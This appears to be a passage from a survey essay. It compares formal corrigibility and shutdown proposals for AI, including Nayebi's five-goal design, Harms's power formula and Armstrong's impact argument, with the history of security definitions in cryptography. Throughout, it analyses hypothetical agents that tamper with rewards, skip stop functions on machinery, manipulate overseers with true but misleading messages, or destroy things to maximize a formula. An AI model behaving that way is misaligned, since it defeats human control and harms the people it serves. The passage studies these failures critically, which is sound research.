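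The other old failure concerned machines without a stop function. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem is deliberately narrower than that of Soares and colleagues, and does not require an agent to keep its successors or equipment under control. A co-author of the 2026 paper, answering a reader, conceded that POST alone gives no guarantee about subagents. The agent will build them if doing so looks good enough at every possible shutdown time.

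The author gave two reasons for optimism. First, the easiest subagent to make is a copy, which would also be neutral, whereas a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require its own training process. Second, a neutral agent wouldn't spend resources hiding its subagents from people, since hiding them would only help it avoid an earlier shutdown. These points are reasonable for copies of an AI but help less with construction machinery, which isn't a copy. A neutral agent will leave out the machinery's stop function if doing so saves a little time and it has no other reason to include it.

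### Five goals in order

Nayebi begins with an impossibility theorem about agents that receive one reward at each step and maximize the total, with later rewards counting for less. The agent's environment has three special features:

- Switching itself off earns the agent 0 forever.
- It can tamper with its reward, fixing it permanently at more than twice the highest ordinary reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give a positive reward.

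Suppose ordinary work earns a reward of at most 1 per step, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, and tampering fixes the reward at 3 per step. Ordinary work is then worth at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, shutting down is worth 0, and tampering is worth 30, so the agent tampers. Nayebi also describes an environment where the only route to a very high reward leads through a catastrophe, and the agent takes it. He concludes that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment of this kind.

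The theorem doesn't seem to cover agents like Holtman's, which judged the future by their present goals and, under certain conditions, had a reason to protect their reward function. Tampering is attractive only to an agent that values the reward it will receive afterwards, whatever that reward then measures.

Nayebi instead gives the assistant five goals and weights each one so heavily that the goals below it can't outweigh it. He uses the version of the off-switch game in which the human and the assistant see different things. The weights in this table are invented, but they meet his conditions if task scores run from −1 to +1 and the smallest possible impact penalty is 0.5.

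| Goal | How the agent scores | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
| Access to the switch | 0, minus any change in the chance that the off switch works | 8 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 if not | 6 |
| Low impact | From 0 down to −1, by a version of attainable utility preservation | 5 |
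| The task | From −1 to +1 | 1 |

Waiting instead of acting gains the agent 2 × 10 = 20 points. In the worst case, waiting would also involve a lie (a loss of 12), the largest possible side effect (5) and the worst task result instead of the best (2). These losses total 19 points, so the agent always waits. Nayebi proves that, in a single round of the game, every optimal agent waits for approval, tells the truth and has the least impact it can, and pursues the task only within those limits.

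Nayebi's definition fixes much of what went wrong in the original off-switch game, where the robot deferred only if it expected to learn something from the human. Nayebi's agent defers because deferring is its main goal, so it defers even if it badly misunderstands the task or knows more than its supervisor.

The drawback is that the agent asks permission before everything it does, so safety depends on the person's answers. Nayebi demonstrates this with an action worth −2 to a person who could have had −1 by switching the agent off. If the person always approves, the agent behaves corrigibly but still does harm. To prove that people benefit overall, he assumes that they refuse whenever their information suggests that shutting the agent down would be better.

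The agent also influences what people know. In the last step of the proof, it chooses the truthful message that leads to the best expected task score, given how the person will respond. If its idea of the task is wrong, it will look for true statements that persuade people to approve the wrong action. Nayebi answers that the impact penalty blocks true but misleading statements that lead towards irreversible outcomes. Those that lead to reversible mistakes still seem possible.

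### What the longer guarantee assumes

Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to agents that learned the five goals imperfectly. He gives an upper limit on the probability that such an agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The fourth desideratum, about subagents, holds because he defines creating a subagent so that the subagent inherits all five goals. Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to have a reason to build obedient successors, but in Nayebi's model it cannot build any other kind unless somebody hacks the agent.

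The limit also requires the learned goals to be close to the true ones in every possible history, including histories unlike anything in training. A capable agent might exploit an error in a rare situation, so meeting this requirement would mean solving much of the original problem.

The proof also assumes that the penalty for breaking a rule exceeds the largest effect that breaking it could have on all later rewards. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can't ensure this if the agent values the next round at least half as much as the present one, and suggests capping rewards instead.

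The stated conditions are much stricter. Here γ is how much the next round counts relative to this one, w is the weight on low impact, and M is the largest possible reward in one round. The penalty for a high-impact action must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), but it is less than w. M includes the weights of all four safety goals, each at least w, so M is more than 4w. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Thornley's point about patience suggests that an agent that cares so little about the next round wouldn't be very useful. A better proof might avoid this limit, but the published conditions don't cover patient agents.

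It is also unclear how the design escapes Nayebi's own impossibility theorem, though it seems to do so because its game doesn't offer the tampering action. The theorem applies to any single number that an agent maximizes over time, including the weighted sum of the design's five scores. In the version published in February 2026, Nayebi explains that the large gaps between the weights make the safety goals dominate this sum. But if the agent could replace the whole sum with a higher constant, it would have the same reason to do so as before. The new version also adds a penalty for changing the agent's goals, but tampering as the theorem defines it would overwrite that penalty too.

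A smaller change between the versions repeats one made earlier in work on impact measures. In 2025, Nayebi compared each action with a world that stayed exactly as it was, which would penalize an agent for changes that other people caused, as in the sushi gridworld. The 2026 version instead uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Nayebi also called the framework "implementable" in 2025, while the 2026 version describes it as a complete formal solution for the off-switch game but not a "turn-key solution" for current language models.

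Nayebi's second impossibility result covers hacked agents. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because no program can tell in every case whether another program will eventually stop (the halting problem). The same limit applies to almost any question about what arbitrary software will eventually do, so it isn't specific to corrigibility. Nayebi also shows that checking a limited number of steps is still practical.

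### A formula that rewarded ruin

Harms rejected the idea of building corrigibility out of separate parts, and compared it to making an animal by crafting each organ and then joining them together. In Harms's view, the parts depend on one another, and they follow from a single aim: the AI should keep its principal, the person it serves, in a position to correct it. In 2024, Harms proposed a formula for the principal's power, which the AI would maximize. With some simplifying assumptions, it is

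power = E[v(f(v′, v))] − E[v(f(v′, v′))]

Here v and v′ are two sets of values a person might have, drawn at random from the same distribution. The function f is the AI's policy. Its first input is the person's actual values, its second is the values the person's action expresses, and its output is what happens to the world. Both terms use v to score the result.

In the first term, the person acts on v, but the values in their head are v′, so the AI can't do well by reading their mind and has to respond to what they do. In the second term, the person acts on v′ instead. The difference is meant to measure how much better things go, judged by v, when the person acts on v rather than on other values. Harms subtracted the second term so that a person whose actions make no difference would have zero power.

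Harms expected the AI to maximize this by doing whatever the person's action asked for. The AI can't easily make the second term worse for v in particular, because neither input contains v. In 2025, Harms found a policy that scores much higher. The AI obeys when the person's action doesn't match their actual values, but when the action does match, it makes the world as bad as possible by the standards of as many values as it can.

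Suppose an AI can paint a house any of ten colours or burn it down. The person is equally likely to favour any of the colours, and values their favourite at 10, any other colour at 0, and a fire at −100. Each score in the first two rows is the first term of the formula minus the second.

| | The AI always obeys | The AI burns the house when action and values match |
|---|---|---|
| v and v′ are the same (1 time in 10) | 10 − 10 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
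| v and v′ differ (9 times in 10) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − (−100) = 110 |
| Average power score | 9 | 99 |
| What a real person gets | 10 | −100 |

In the second term, the AI always burns the house, because the action and the values are both v′ and therefore always match. The formula subtracts this term, so a large loss there becomes a large gain in the score. In the first term, the action and the values usually differ, so the AI usually obeys. When v and v′ happen to be the same, the two terms cancel and the fire does not lower the score. Outside the formula, people normally act on their own values, and this AI burns the house when they do.

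An AI that maximizes the formula perfectly is extremely dangerous, even if its code has no errors and it has no false beliefs about the person. This is one of the field's clearest examples of an AI that satisfies a formal criterion and still fails. The cause is a subtracted term, like the one behind the runaway machinery in the 2015 design. After finding the flaw, Harms reached almost the same rule about minus signs as the one on Arbital.

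No earlier reader had pointed out the problem. Harms found it while working through a toy example at another researcher's request. Harms added that few people had examined the mathematics closely and that, as far as Harms knew, no colleague at the institute had checked it seriously. So the problem went unreported for about a year largely because the formula got little scrutiny.

Harms considered two patches. The simpler one deletes the subtracted term, so in the house example the obedient AI scores 10 and the other AI scores −1. But if a person's action doesn't make their wishes clear, the AI would serve whatever values are most typical. Most values are easier to satisfy with more power, so the AI might gather power while it waits for clearer instructions.

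The other patch keeps the subtraction but, in the second term, gives the person a third set of values drawn at random, so that action and values no longer match automatically. In the house example, the obedient AI still scores 9, and the destructive one falls to 8.1. Harms thought this removed the AI's reason to check for a match, but disliked the extra complexity and the remaining minus sign, and didn't think the result captured what power means. Harms discarded the formula, keeping it only as a warning.

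Harms still considers corrigibility a more promising target than the whole of human values, because it is simpler and a near miss might be recoverable. Harms had already warned readers in 2024 not to rely on the mathematics, and argued that finding a simple, coherent concept of corrigibility mattered more than writing a precise formula to train an AI on.

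## How did counterexamples change the definitions of security in cryptography?

Until the early 1980s, cryptographers had no agreed definition of secrecy. According to Rogaway, they trusted an encryption scheme for as long as capable people failed to break it. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali instead began by defining what it means for encryption to hide a message. They then described a scheme and proved that it met the definition, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

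Secrecy is harder to define than it sounds. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, gives examples of conditions that seem sensible but that a useless scheme can meet:

| Condition | A useless scheme that meets it |
|---|---|
| Decrypting an encrypted message gives back the original | Send the message as it is |
| Nobody can work out the secret key, even from many messages and their encrypted forms | Ignore the key and send the message as it is |
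| Nobody can recover the whole message from its encrypted form | Encrypt the second half and leave the first half readable |

Goldreich adds that the examples relate to real events. People built schemes, showed that they met conditions like these, and later saw them broken.

### Two definitions of secrecy

Goldwasser and Micali's definition, semantic security, covers partial information. It requires that seeing a message's encrypted form (the ciphertext) gives an attacker with realistic computing power almost no help in working out anything about the message. A scheme that leaves half the message readable fails this requirement.

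This definition matches what people mean by secrecy, but it is hard to check because it covers every fact anybody might want to know about any message. A second definition uses a game like the one for random-looking bits. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The sender tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and the attacker guesses from the ciphertext which message it contains. The scheme is secure if no realistic attacker is right noticeably more than 50% of the time.

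The two definitions look very different, but Rogaway credits Goldwasser and Micali with proving that such alternatives are equivalent. Suppose an attacker can tell from a ciphertext whether the message mentions a merger, and is right 60% of the time for both kinds of message. In the game, that attacker can submit one message of each kind and win 60% of the time. Conversely, if an attacker wins the game 60% of the time with some pair of messages, and a sender is equally likely to send either one, the ciphertext helps the attacker guess which was sent better than chance. A scheme that fails one definition therefore fails the other. This is some evidence that both describe a real property, since they start from different ideas and accept the same schemes.

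The definition also ruled out public-key schemes that always encrypt the same message in the same way. In public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt both candidate messages and see which result matches the ciphertext. To prevent this, secure public-key encryption has to use fresh randomness each time. Rogaway says practitioners silently absorbed this idea.

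### Doubling a sealed bid

ElGamal encryption, published in 1985, uses arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number p, much as hours wrap around at 12. The receiver chooses a secret number x and publishes a base g and the value h = gˣ. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends

(gʳ, m × hʳ)

The receiver raises the first number to the power x to get hʳ, then divides the second number by hʳ. With suitably chosen numbers, ElGamal meets Goldwasser and Micali's definition, assuming hʳ looks random to anyone who knows only g, h and gʳ.

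Suppose an auctioneer uses ElGamal to collect sealed bids. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, but p = 23 is enough to show the problem. Let g = 2 and x = 6, so h = 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. A bidder offers 4 and picks r = 5. The first number is 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. Since 18⁵ is 3 modulo 23, the second number is 4 × 3 = 12, and the encrypted bid is (9, 12).

A rival copies the encrypted bid and doubles the second number, which gives 24, or 1 after wrapping around. The auctioneer receives (9, 1), computes 9⁶, which wraps around to 3, and divides 1 by 3 to get 8, because 3 × 8 = 24, which wraps around to 1. The rival has bid exactly twice the first bid without learning it. The rival can also refresh the randomness so the auctioneer won't notice that the two bids have the same first number.

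ElGamal hides the bid, but a sealed-bid auction also needs to stop people from making a bid that depends on somebody else's, and Goldwasser and Micali's definition doesn't cover that. In 1991, Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor used bidding for a contract to motivate a further requirement, non-malleability. Under this requirement, seeing a ciphertext should not help an attacker produce a different ciphertext whose message has a known relation to the original message.

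Other researchers had been studying a different threat, from attackers who can get some messages decrypted. In the game for chosen-ciphertext security, the attacker again has to say which of two messages a target ciphertext contains, but can also ask for the decryption of any other ciphertext. In 1990, Moni Naor and Moti Yung allowed such requests only before the attacker sees the target. In 1991, Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon also allowed them after the attacker sees it.

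The game doesn't mention bids or related messages, yet ElGamal loses it. The attacker doubles the second number of the target, asks for the decryption of the result, which the rules allow because it is a different ciphertext, and halves the answer. In 1998, Mihir Bellare, Anand Desai, David Pointcheval and Rogaway worked out how the definitions are related:

| What the attacker can have decrypted | Does hiding the message guarantee non-malleability? |
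|---|---|
| Nothing | No; ElGamal is a counterexample |
| Anything, but only before seeing the target | No |
| Anything except the target, before and after seeing it | Yes; the two requirements are equivalent |

In its strongest form, then, a definition about powerful attackers turned out to be the same as one about related messages.

It was less clear that such attackers existed, since few people would decrypt messages for a stranger. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were doing something close to this. The servers used RSA encryption and expected each decrypted message to begin with two fixed bytes, and some replied with a distinctive error if the bytes were wrong. Because RSA lets an attacker multiply a hidden message by a chosen number, Bleichenbacher's attacker can try one number after another on a captured message and submit each result. Whenever the server accepts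 the format, the attacker knows the product lies in a narrow range, which rules out many possibilities for the original message. After roughly a million attempts, only one possibility remains.

Bleichenbacher's attack showed that the stronger definition, by then seven years old, described a real danger. It didn't refute a security proof, because the format he attacked had none. Goldreich writes that people once considered unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks contrived, but that these attacks later harmed real systems.

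Some designs already met the new definition, but the one by Dolev, Dwork and Naor was too slow for practical use. In 1998, Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published an efficient one. It extends ElGamal with numbers that let the receiver detect and reject an altered ciphertext.

Even this definition was not entirely settled. Koblitz and Menezes report that in 2009, Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz found several differences between versions of it that people had treated as the same. The three warned others to be careful even with "minor" details of definitions.

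### Privacy and authenticity together

People who encrypt messages usually also want to stop others from altering them. By the 1990s, cryptographers had one definition for the privacy of shared-key encryption and another for message authentication, in which the sender attaches a short tag that lets the receiver detect changes. Most people assumed anyone who wanted both could use both. Rogaway thinks the combined goal, authenticated encryption, had no definition until about 2000 mainly because nobody noticed it needed one.

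There are several ways to combine encryption with authentication, and not all of them are secure. For example, a sender might encrypt a message and attach a tag computed from the unencrypted text. With many tagging methods, identical messages then carry identical tags, so an eavesdropper can see when the sender repeats a message.

Under the definition that Rogaway describes, an encryption scheme is good if no realistic attacker scores well in either of two contests. In the privacy contest, the attacker must distinguish real ciphertexts from random strings of the same length. In the authenticity contest, the attacker sees the ciphertexts of any messages it chooses, then must produce a new ciphertext that the receiver accepts.

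Soon afterwards, Charanjit Jutla designed a scheme that provided both properties with little more computation than privacy alone requires. Rogaway considers the definition essential for working out whether the scheme was correct. The US National Security Agency then published a fast scheme called dual counter mode. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, as did another team. He says he is not especially skilled at attacks and credits the definition. Somebody who knows the game's exact rules and goal can look for a strategy that obeys the rules and defeats the goal.

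Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, uses shared-key encryption to argue that people invent definitions instead of discovering them. In the late 1990s, he saw only one reasonable way to define it, as a procedure that takes a key and a message and makes its own random choices. He later preferred a procedure that makes no random choices, takes an extra input that changes with every message, and also guarantees authenticity. The older definition leaves programmers to produce good random numbers and add authentication themselves, and they often get this wrong. Definitions, he writes, "emerge, change, and die out" far more often than people imagine.

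Some of the mistakes were his own. With Bellare, he had defined what it means for two parties to agree on a temporary secret key over a network that the attacker controls. Their definition used a game in which the attacker receives either the real key or a random one and has to say which it is. In a version from 1995, the attacker could make no more requests after receiving the key. Rackoff then found a protocol that met this definition but was insecure for some applications that went on to use the key. Letting the attacker make more requests after receiving the key solved the problem.

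Another part of the definition had to identify which two participants should share a key. The first attempt compared the messages each had sent and received. The 1995 version replaced this with an abstract matching function, which Rogaway regretted almost immediately because it was hard to explain and use. By 2000, he and his colleagues had switched to explicit session labels. He concludes that choices that don't capture a strong intuition are usually wrong. He also worries about a "crisis of complexity", in which the definitions and proofs for very ambitious goals become so long that he no longer finds them convincing.

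Even the standard definition of security for shared-key encryption misses some attacks. Koblitz and Menezes describe how Antoine Joux and colleagues noticed that it assumes the attacker submits a whole message before seeing any of the ciphertext. But a smart card may encrypt a message one block at a time and return each block at once, so the attacker can choose the next block after seeing the last one encrypted. Cipher block chaining, a very widely used method, is insecure against such an attacker, as are some schemes with security proofs.

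### Definitions that nothing can meet

In all these cases, the definition accepted too much. A definition can also exclude everything, as one did for hash functions, which condense a string of any length into a short one. A hash function should be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two different strings with the same result. Rogaway considers a function with 160-bit results. There are 2¹⁶¹ strings of 161 bits but only 2¹⁶⁰ possible results, so some of those strings must collide. There is therefore a short program that prints two colliding strings, even if nobody knows how to write it. If "collision-resistant" means that no efficient program finds a collision, no hash function qualifies.

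The usual remedy was to define security for a large family of hash functions and pick one at random, since no short program can contain a collision for every member. Rogaway found this dishonest, because the hash functions people use don't come in families. In 2006, he suggested keeping those functions and changing the theorems instead, so that each theorem gives an explicit method for turning any attack on a protocol into a collision. Anyone who could break the protocol could then also write down a collision.

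Obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still works but doesn't reveal how, posed a much more serious obstacle. A company might use it to publish software that contains a secret key. In 2001, Boaz Barak, Goldreich and five colleagues studied the most natural definition, virtual black-box obfuscation. It requires that anything people can work out from the rewritten code, they could also work out by running the program and looking at its outputs. The researchers proved that no method can do this for every program.

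The proof imagines two programs that contain the same two long random numbers, a and b.

- The first program outputs b if its input is a, and otherwise outputs 0.
- The second takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b.

Somebody who has the code of both can feed the first program to the second and get 1, however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them. Somebody who can only run them on chosen inputs will almost certainly never guess a, so the first program looks just like one that always outputs 0. The code therefore always reveals something that the outputs don't. A better obfuscator can't prevent this, because the argument uses only the fact that the scrambled programs still work. (The full proof has to do more, for example to merge the two into a single program.)

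Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. This doesn't directly guarantee that anything is hidden, and for twelve years nobody had a plausible way to achieve it. In 2013, Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed one, and Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how the definition could be used to hide secrets. Roughly, they prove that a program containing a secret behaves the same as another program without it. Since nobody can tell the obfuscated versions apart, the first must hide the secret.

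The early obfuscation schemes relied on multilinear maps, and Koblitz and Menezes report that attacks on those maps led to attacks on several of the schemes. The definition stayed the same, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Sahai showed how to meet it under assumptions that cryptographers had studied for longer. The impossibility theorem saved researchers from trying to repair a hopeless definition. It also identified exactly where that definition demanded too much, which helped them find one worth pursuing.

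### Proofs and attacks on web traffic

The protocol that protects web traffic, first called SSL and then TLS, has a much less orderly history. Its early versions attached an authentication tag to each message, added filler to reach a standard length, and encrypted the result with cipher block chaining. In 2001, Hugo Krawczyk proved that this method of tagging and then encrypting is secure, and assured readers that current implementations were safe. His model left out the filler. Koblitz and Menezes point out that it also assumed a fresh random starting value for each packet, whereas the real protocol reused the end of the previous packet.

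Two years later, Brice Canvel and colleagues used the filler to read encrypted data. The attacker alters a captured message and sends it to the receiver. The receiver rejects the message at once if the filler is malformed, but if the filler is valid, it checks the tag first and rejects the message a moment later. By timing the rejection, the attacker learns whether the filler was valid, and valid filler reveals the value of the last byte. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so a few hundred attempts are enough. Every failed attempt ends the connection, so the attack works best on data that a program sends repeatedly, such as an email password.

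Designers and researchers responded, and others attacked again:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | TLS 1.1 makes receivers check the tag even if the filler is wrong; a tiny difference in timing remains, which people think too small to exploit |
| 2011 | Kenneth Paterson and colleagues prove TLS 1.1 secure in a model where the receiver never reveals why it rejected a message |
| 2011 | The BEAST attack exploits the predictable starting values in TLS 1.0 |
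| 2013 | Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploit the tiny timing difference that remained in TLS 1.1 |
| 2014 | The POODLE attack exploits the filler in SSL 3.0, whose contents the protocol had left unspecified |
| 2018 | TLS 1.3 drops cipher block chaining in favour of an authenticated encryption scheme |

Koblitz and Menezes describe this as a repeating cycle. A proof leaves out a detail, an attack exploits it, and researchers change the protocol and the model to exclude that attack. The cycle is real, but it repeats less often than the list suggests. BEAST and POODLE worked on old versions that were still in use, and TLS 1.1 had already corrected the problem with starting values. The clearest repetition is the 2001 proof and 2003 attack, followed by the 2011 proof and 2013 attack. Even in 2011, Paterson and his colleagues had warned that their result might not apply if receivers revealed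 the reason for an error.

None of these attacks contradicted a theorem. In both rounds, the attacker learned why the receiver had rejected a message, as Bleichenbacher's attacker had in 1998. In the definition of authenticated encryption, a receiver answers every invalid message with the same symbol. A real receiver that takes slightly longer to reject some invalid messages does not fit this definition. Cryptographers had understood this kind of attack for years and still had trouble preventing it in real systems.

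### Attacks through the device

Besides timing and power consumption, side-channel attacks can use a device's radio emissions or deliberately make it malfunction. In 2001, James Manger used a side channel to attack a version of RSA encryption designed to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks. He timed how long decryption took to fail, or looked at the error messages.

The most prominent attempt at a general definition is leakage resilience, which requires a scheme to stay secure even if the attacker learns a limited amount about the secret key, say half its bits. In *Another look at security definitions*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) criticize this model and others, and report a "surprising amount of uncertainty" about what the right definitions are. The paper was published despite very unfavourable reports from both referees.

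In their later survey, Koblitz and Menezes explain why they consider a general model hopeless. How much a device leaks depends on how it was built and how close the attacker can get, so nobody can guarantee that the leak will stay below half the key. A leakage-resilient scheme is also more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit and makes practical protection harder to add. Finally, a defense against one attack can make another easier. For example, programmers sometimes hide whether a key bit is 0 or 1 by adding dummy steps so that both cases take equally long. An attacker who can make the device malfunction can then look for the dummy steps, because an error in them changes nothing.

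Rogaway is less troubled by unrealistic models. He notes that the standard model in cryptography ignores the time real computers take, the power they use and the radiation they leak, but has often worked anyway. He also mentions early work by Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin that aimed to include physical leaks in the theory.

Practice since then suggests that the problem can be partly solved. Many programmers follow a rule called constant time, which forbids the order of instructions and the memory addresses a program uses from depending on secrets. Software can check this rule, and it stops many timing attacks. In 2018, the Spectre attacks showed that processors run some instructions provisionally and then discard the results, which can leak secrets even from programs that follow the rule. Researchers responded with stricter versions of it. These rules don't cover leaks through power consumption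 or errors induced by an attacker, so Koblitz and Menezes may well be right that a model of everything is hopeless. But they seem too pessimistic if they mean that no important part of the problem can be usefully defined.

### Were the proofs to blame?

The argument about definitions had begun earlier, when Koblitz and Menezes (2004) claimed in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich wrote his essay in reply and called these claims "utterly wrong".

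He mainly argues that cryptography needs precise definitions more than other subjects do because it deals with an opponent. The attacker acts after the designer has finished and deliberately creates unusual conditions, so the designer's intuition about normal conditions is a poor guide. Designers should assume only a limit on the attacker's computing power rather than guess the attacker's strategy, and should write down in advance everything they want to protect. If they leave this vague, they are likely to discover what they forgot when somebody exploits it.

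Goldreich also thinks that critics blame the wrong thing when a scheme with a proof turns out to be useless. Somebody could correctly prove that nobody can find the key of a scheme that sends messages unencrypted. The mistake would be in the choice of what to prove, and the way to fix it is to use a better definition of security.

The two sides also disagree about contrived counterexamples. As Goldreich reads them, Koblitz and Menezes find it encouraging when researchers can break a principle only with an artificial example, since this may mean that no natural one exists. He answers that researchers often haven't looked for a natural one, and that an artificial example shows the conceptual mistake more clearly because it has fewer distracting details. An example that is contrived in one setting may also be natural in another. The two programs in the obfuscation proof are artificial. Most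 ordinary programs may not have this problem, but anyone relying on that would first have to define "ordinary".

Both sides have some evidence. Krawczyk's assurance about TLS is the sort of misleading guarantee that Koblitz and Menezes object to. But the message format that Bleichenbacher broke had no security proof, and people who knew the right definition broke the NSA's dual counter mode in less than a day. These two examples fit Goldreich's claim that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than carefully analysed ones, though he gives no count.

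The positions are also closer than the tone suggests, since Koblitz and Menezes accept in their later survey that proofs make designers more precise. Goldreich wrote his reply before they made their case about leakage resilience and before most of the TLS attacks, so it doesn't address either.

### Signatures and the HAWK attack

The standard definition of a secure signature has stayed the same since 1984, even though it does not rule out Bob's trick of claiming Alice's winning lottery ticket. Koblitz and Menezes report that in 2015 researchers found the same trick worked against a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, the world's most popular issuer of the certificates that identify websites. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any site and then intercepted its traffic. The designers fixed the protocol before anybody used it.

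One simple defense is to include the signer's public key in every signed message and have the recipient check it. Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2023) studied a set of formal properties beyond unforgeability. One of them, exclusive ownership, rules out Bob's trick by requiring that nobody can find a second key under which Alice's signature is also valid. They also described an efficient way to add these properties to an existing scheme and proved that it works. Struck and Weishäupl (2025), in *A Framework for Advanced Signature Notions*, organized the known properties into a general framework and found new ones.

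The basic requirement for new signature schemes, though, is still the one from 1984, according to a comment under NIST's *Announcement of the Onarmp Round 2 Candidates* (2024). One of the candidates, HAWK, was designed to withstand quantum computers. It disguises a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions (1,024 in HAWK-512). Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognize that two lattices are the same shape seen from different angles.

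HAWK's designers proved that forging a signature is about as hard as another problem, which they defined themselves. In this problem, an attacker receives many short vectors from the disguised lattice and has to find one more. van Gent and Pulles (2025) recount that in 2024 other researchers found a symmetry of the lattice that solves it. The HAWK team then amended the problem so that vectors obtained through the symmetry no longer count as new. Researchers can evidently patch assumptions as well as definitions. Koblitz and Menezes warn about assumptions that closely resemble the attacker's task, since making such an assumption is little better than hoping the scheme is secure.

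Van Gent and Pulles also proved that a suitable further symmetry would let an attacker recover the secret key by solving a problem of half the size. In 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), this took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with one researcher giving occasional guidance. The attack uses the public key to construct a second lattice, and one of the shortest vectors in that lattice reveals the symmetry. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate the number of basic computing steps needed to recover a key:

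| Version | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

For HAWK-512, this is about four trillion times less work, although 2¹⁰⁸ steps is still far more than any real computer can carry out. Straznickas and Weis also recovered keys for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in a few hours on one server.

The definition of a secure signature was not at fault. Somebody who has the secret key can sign anything, which the 1984 definition already counts as a break. Nor did the attack contradict the theorem about forgery, since the same key also makes it easy to find new short vectors. What failed was the assumption that recovering a key of a given size takes as much work as the designers had estimated. The work still grows exponentially with the size of the key, and one of the designers, Léo Ducas, told Leiden University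 that HAWK was less secure than hoped but not completely broken. (Another 2026 paper, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, describes an algorithm that would make key recovery feasible at every size, but only if four unproven assumptions about numbers hold.)

The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that doubling the size of HAWK's keys would in theory restore the lost security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would remove, so the team withdrew the scheme. NIST had already said that spring that a primary challenge for HAWK would be understanding its "relatively novel security assumptions", as quoted in a comment under *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

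HAWK had failed in another way a month earlier. Its designers claimed that it also had the newer properties beyond unforgeability, without any modification. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted this by constructing abnormal public keys for which an all-zero signature is valid for practically every message. HAWK's key generator would never produce these keys, but its signature checker didn't reject them, and the definitions of the newer properties let the attacker choose the public key. The published proofs had missed one case, and in three places they assumed that the attacker's key would look like an honestly generated one. Dao proves that a stricter check would restore one of the broken properties for a simple class of keys, but does not claim that it would restore the rest.

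## What is the case that alignment resists formal definition?

Cryptographers improved their definitions by learning from the ones that failed, so anyone who expects alignment to be different has to explain why. The argument that alignment has no formal definition has three premises: formal safety criteria have failed many times, the failures share a cause, and no formal repair can remove that cause. Most people whose work supports one of these premises do not accept the conclusion.

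### Many failures, few attempts

Hardly anybody disputes that many attempts have failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe more of them in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They ran workshops where mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, tried to design an AI with a button that switches it from one utility function to another.

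If a programmer simply wrote code to swap the functions when somebody presses the button, an AI still pursuing U₁ would delete that code. Combining the two functions into one, even if they are scaled to be worth the same, eventually gives the AI the same motives to cause or prevent a press that Soares and colleagues found in 2015. Some later proposals in effect made the AI believe that nobody could ever press the button. Such an AI would terrify the user into pressing it after every setback, for the same reason that the agent betting on a coin built its mechanical arm.

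Nobody at the workshops had a really good idea. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that this leaves approaches unexplored, since people have put far less effort into the problem than into string theory. The list of failures is long partly because a few researchers kept returning to the same few designs.

### Human preferences as the missing ingredient

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, argues that nobody can define low impact, corrigibility or similar properties without building in some human preferences. This would explain many of the failed definitions.

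He imagines developers who announce a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and the developers can't remember which. People would care greatly about the difference. But a utility function could give 100 points for an hour without a yellow light in the room and an astronomically large penalty otherwise. Starting the war is the low-impact choice under that function. The function is absurd, but a definition that treats all utility functions alike has to include it.

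Suppose an action counts as low-impact only if, compared with doing nothing, it changes expected utility by at most 0.01 for every utility function with values between 0 and 1. One of these functions gives 1 to worlds where the yellow light is on and 0 to all others. Turning on the light changes its expected value from 0 to 1, the largest change possible. Starting a war causes an equally large change for the function that gives 1 to worlds with a war and 0 to all others. Only actions that change no event's probability by more than 0.01 pass the test, so the agent can do almost nothing.

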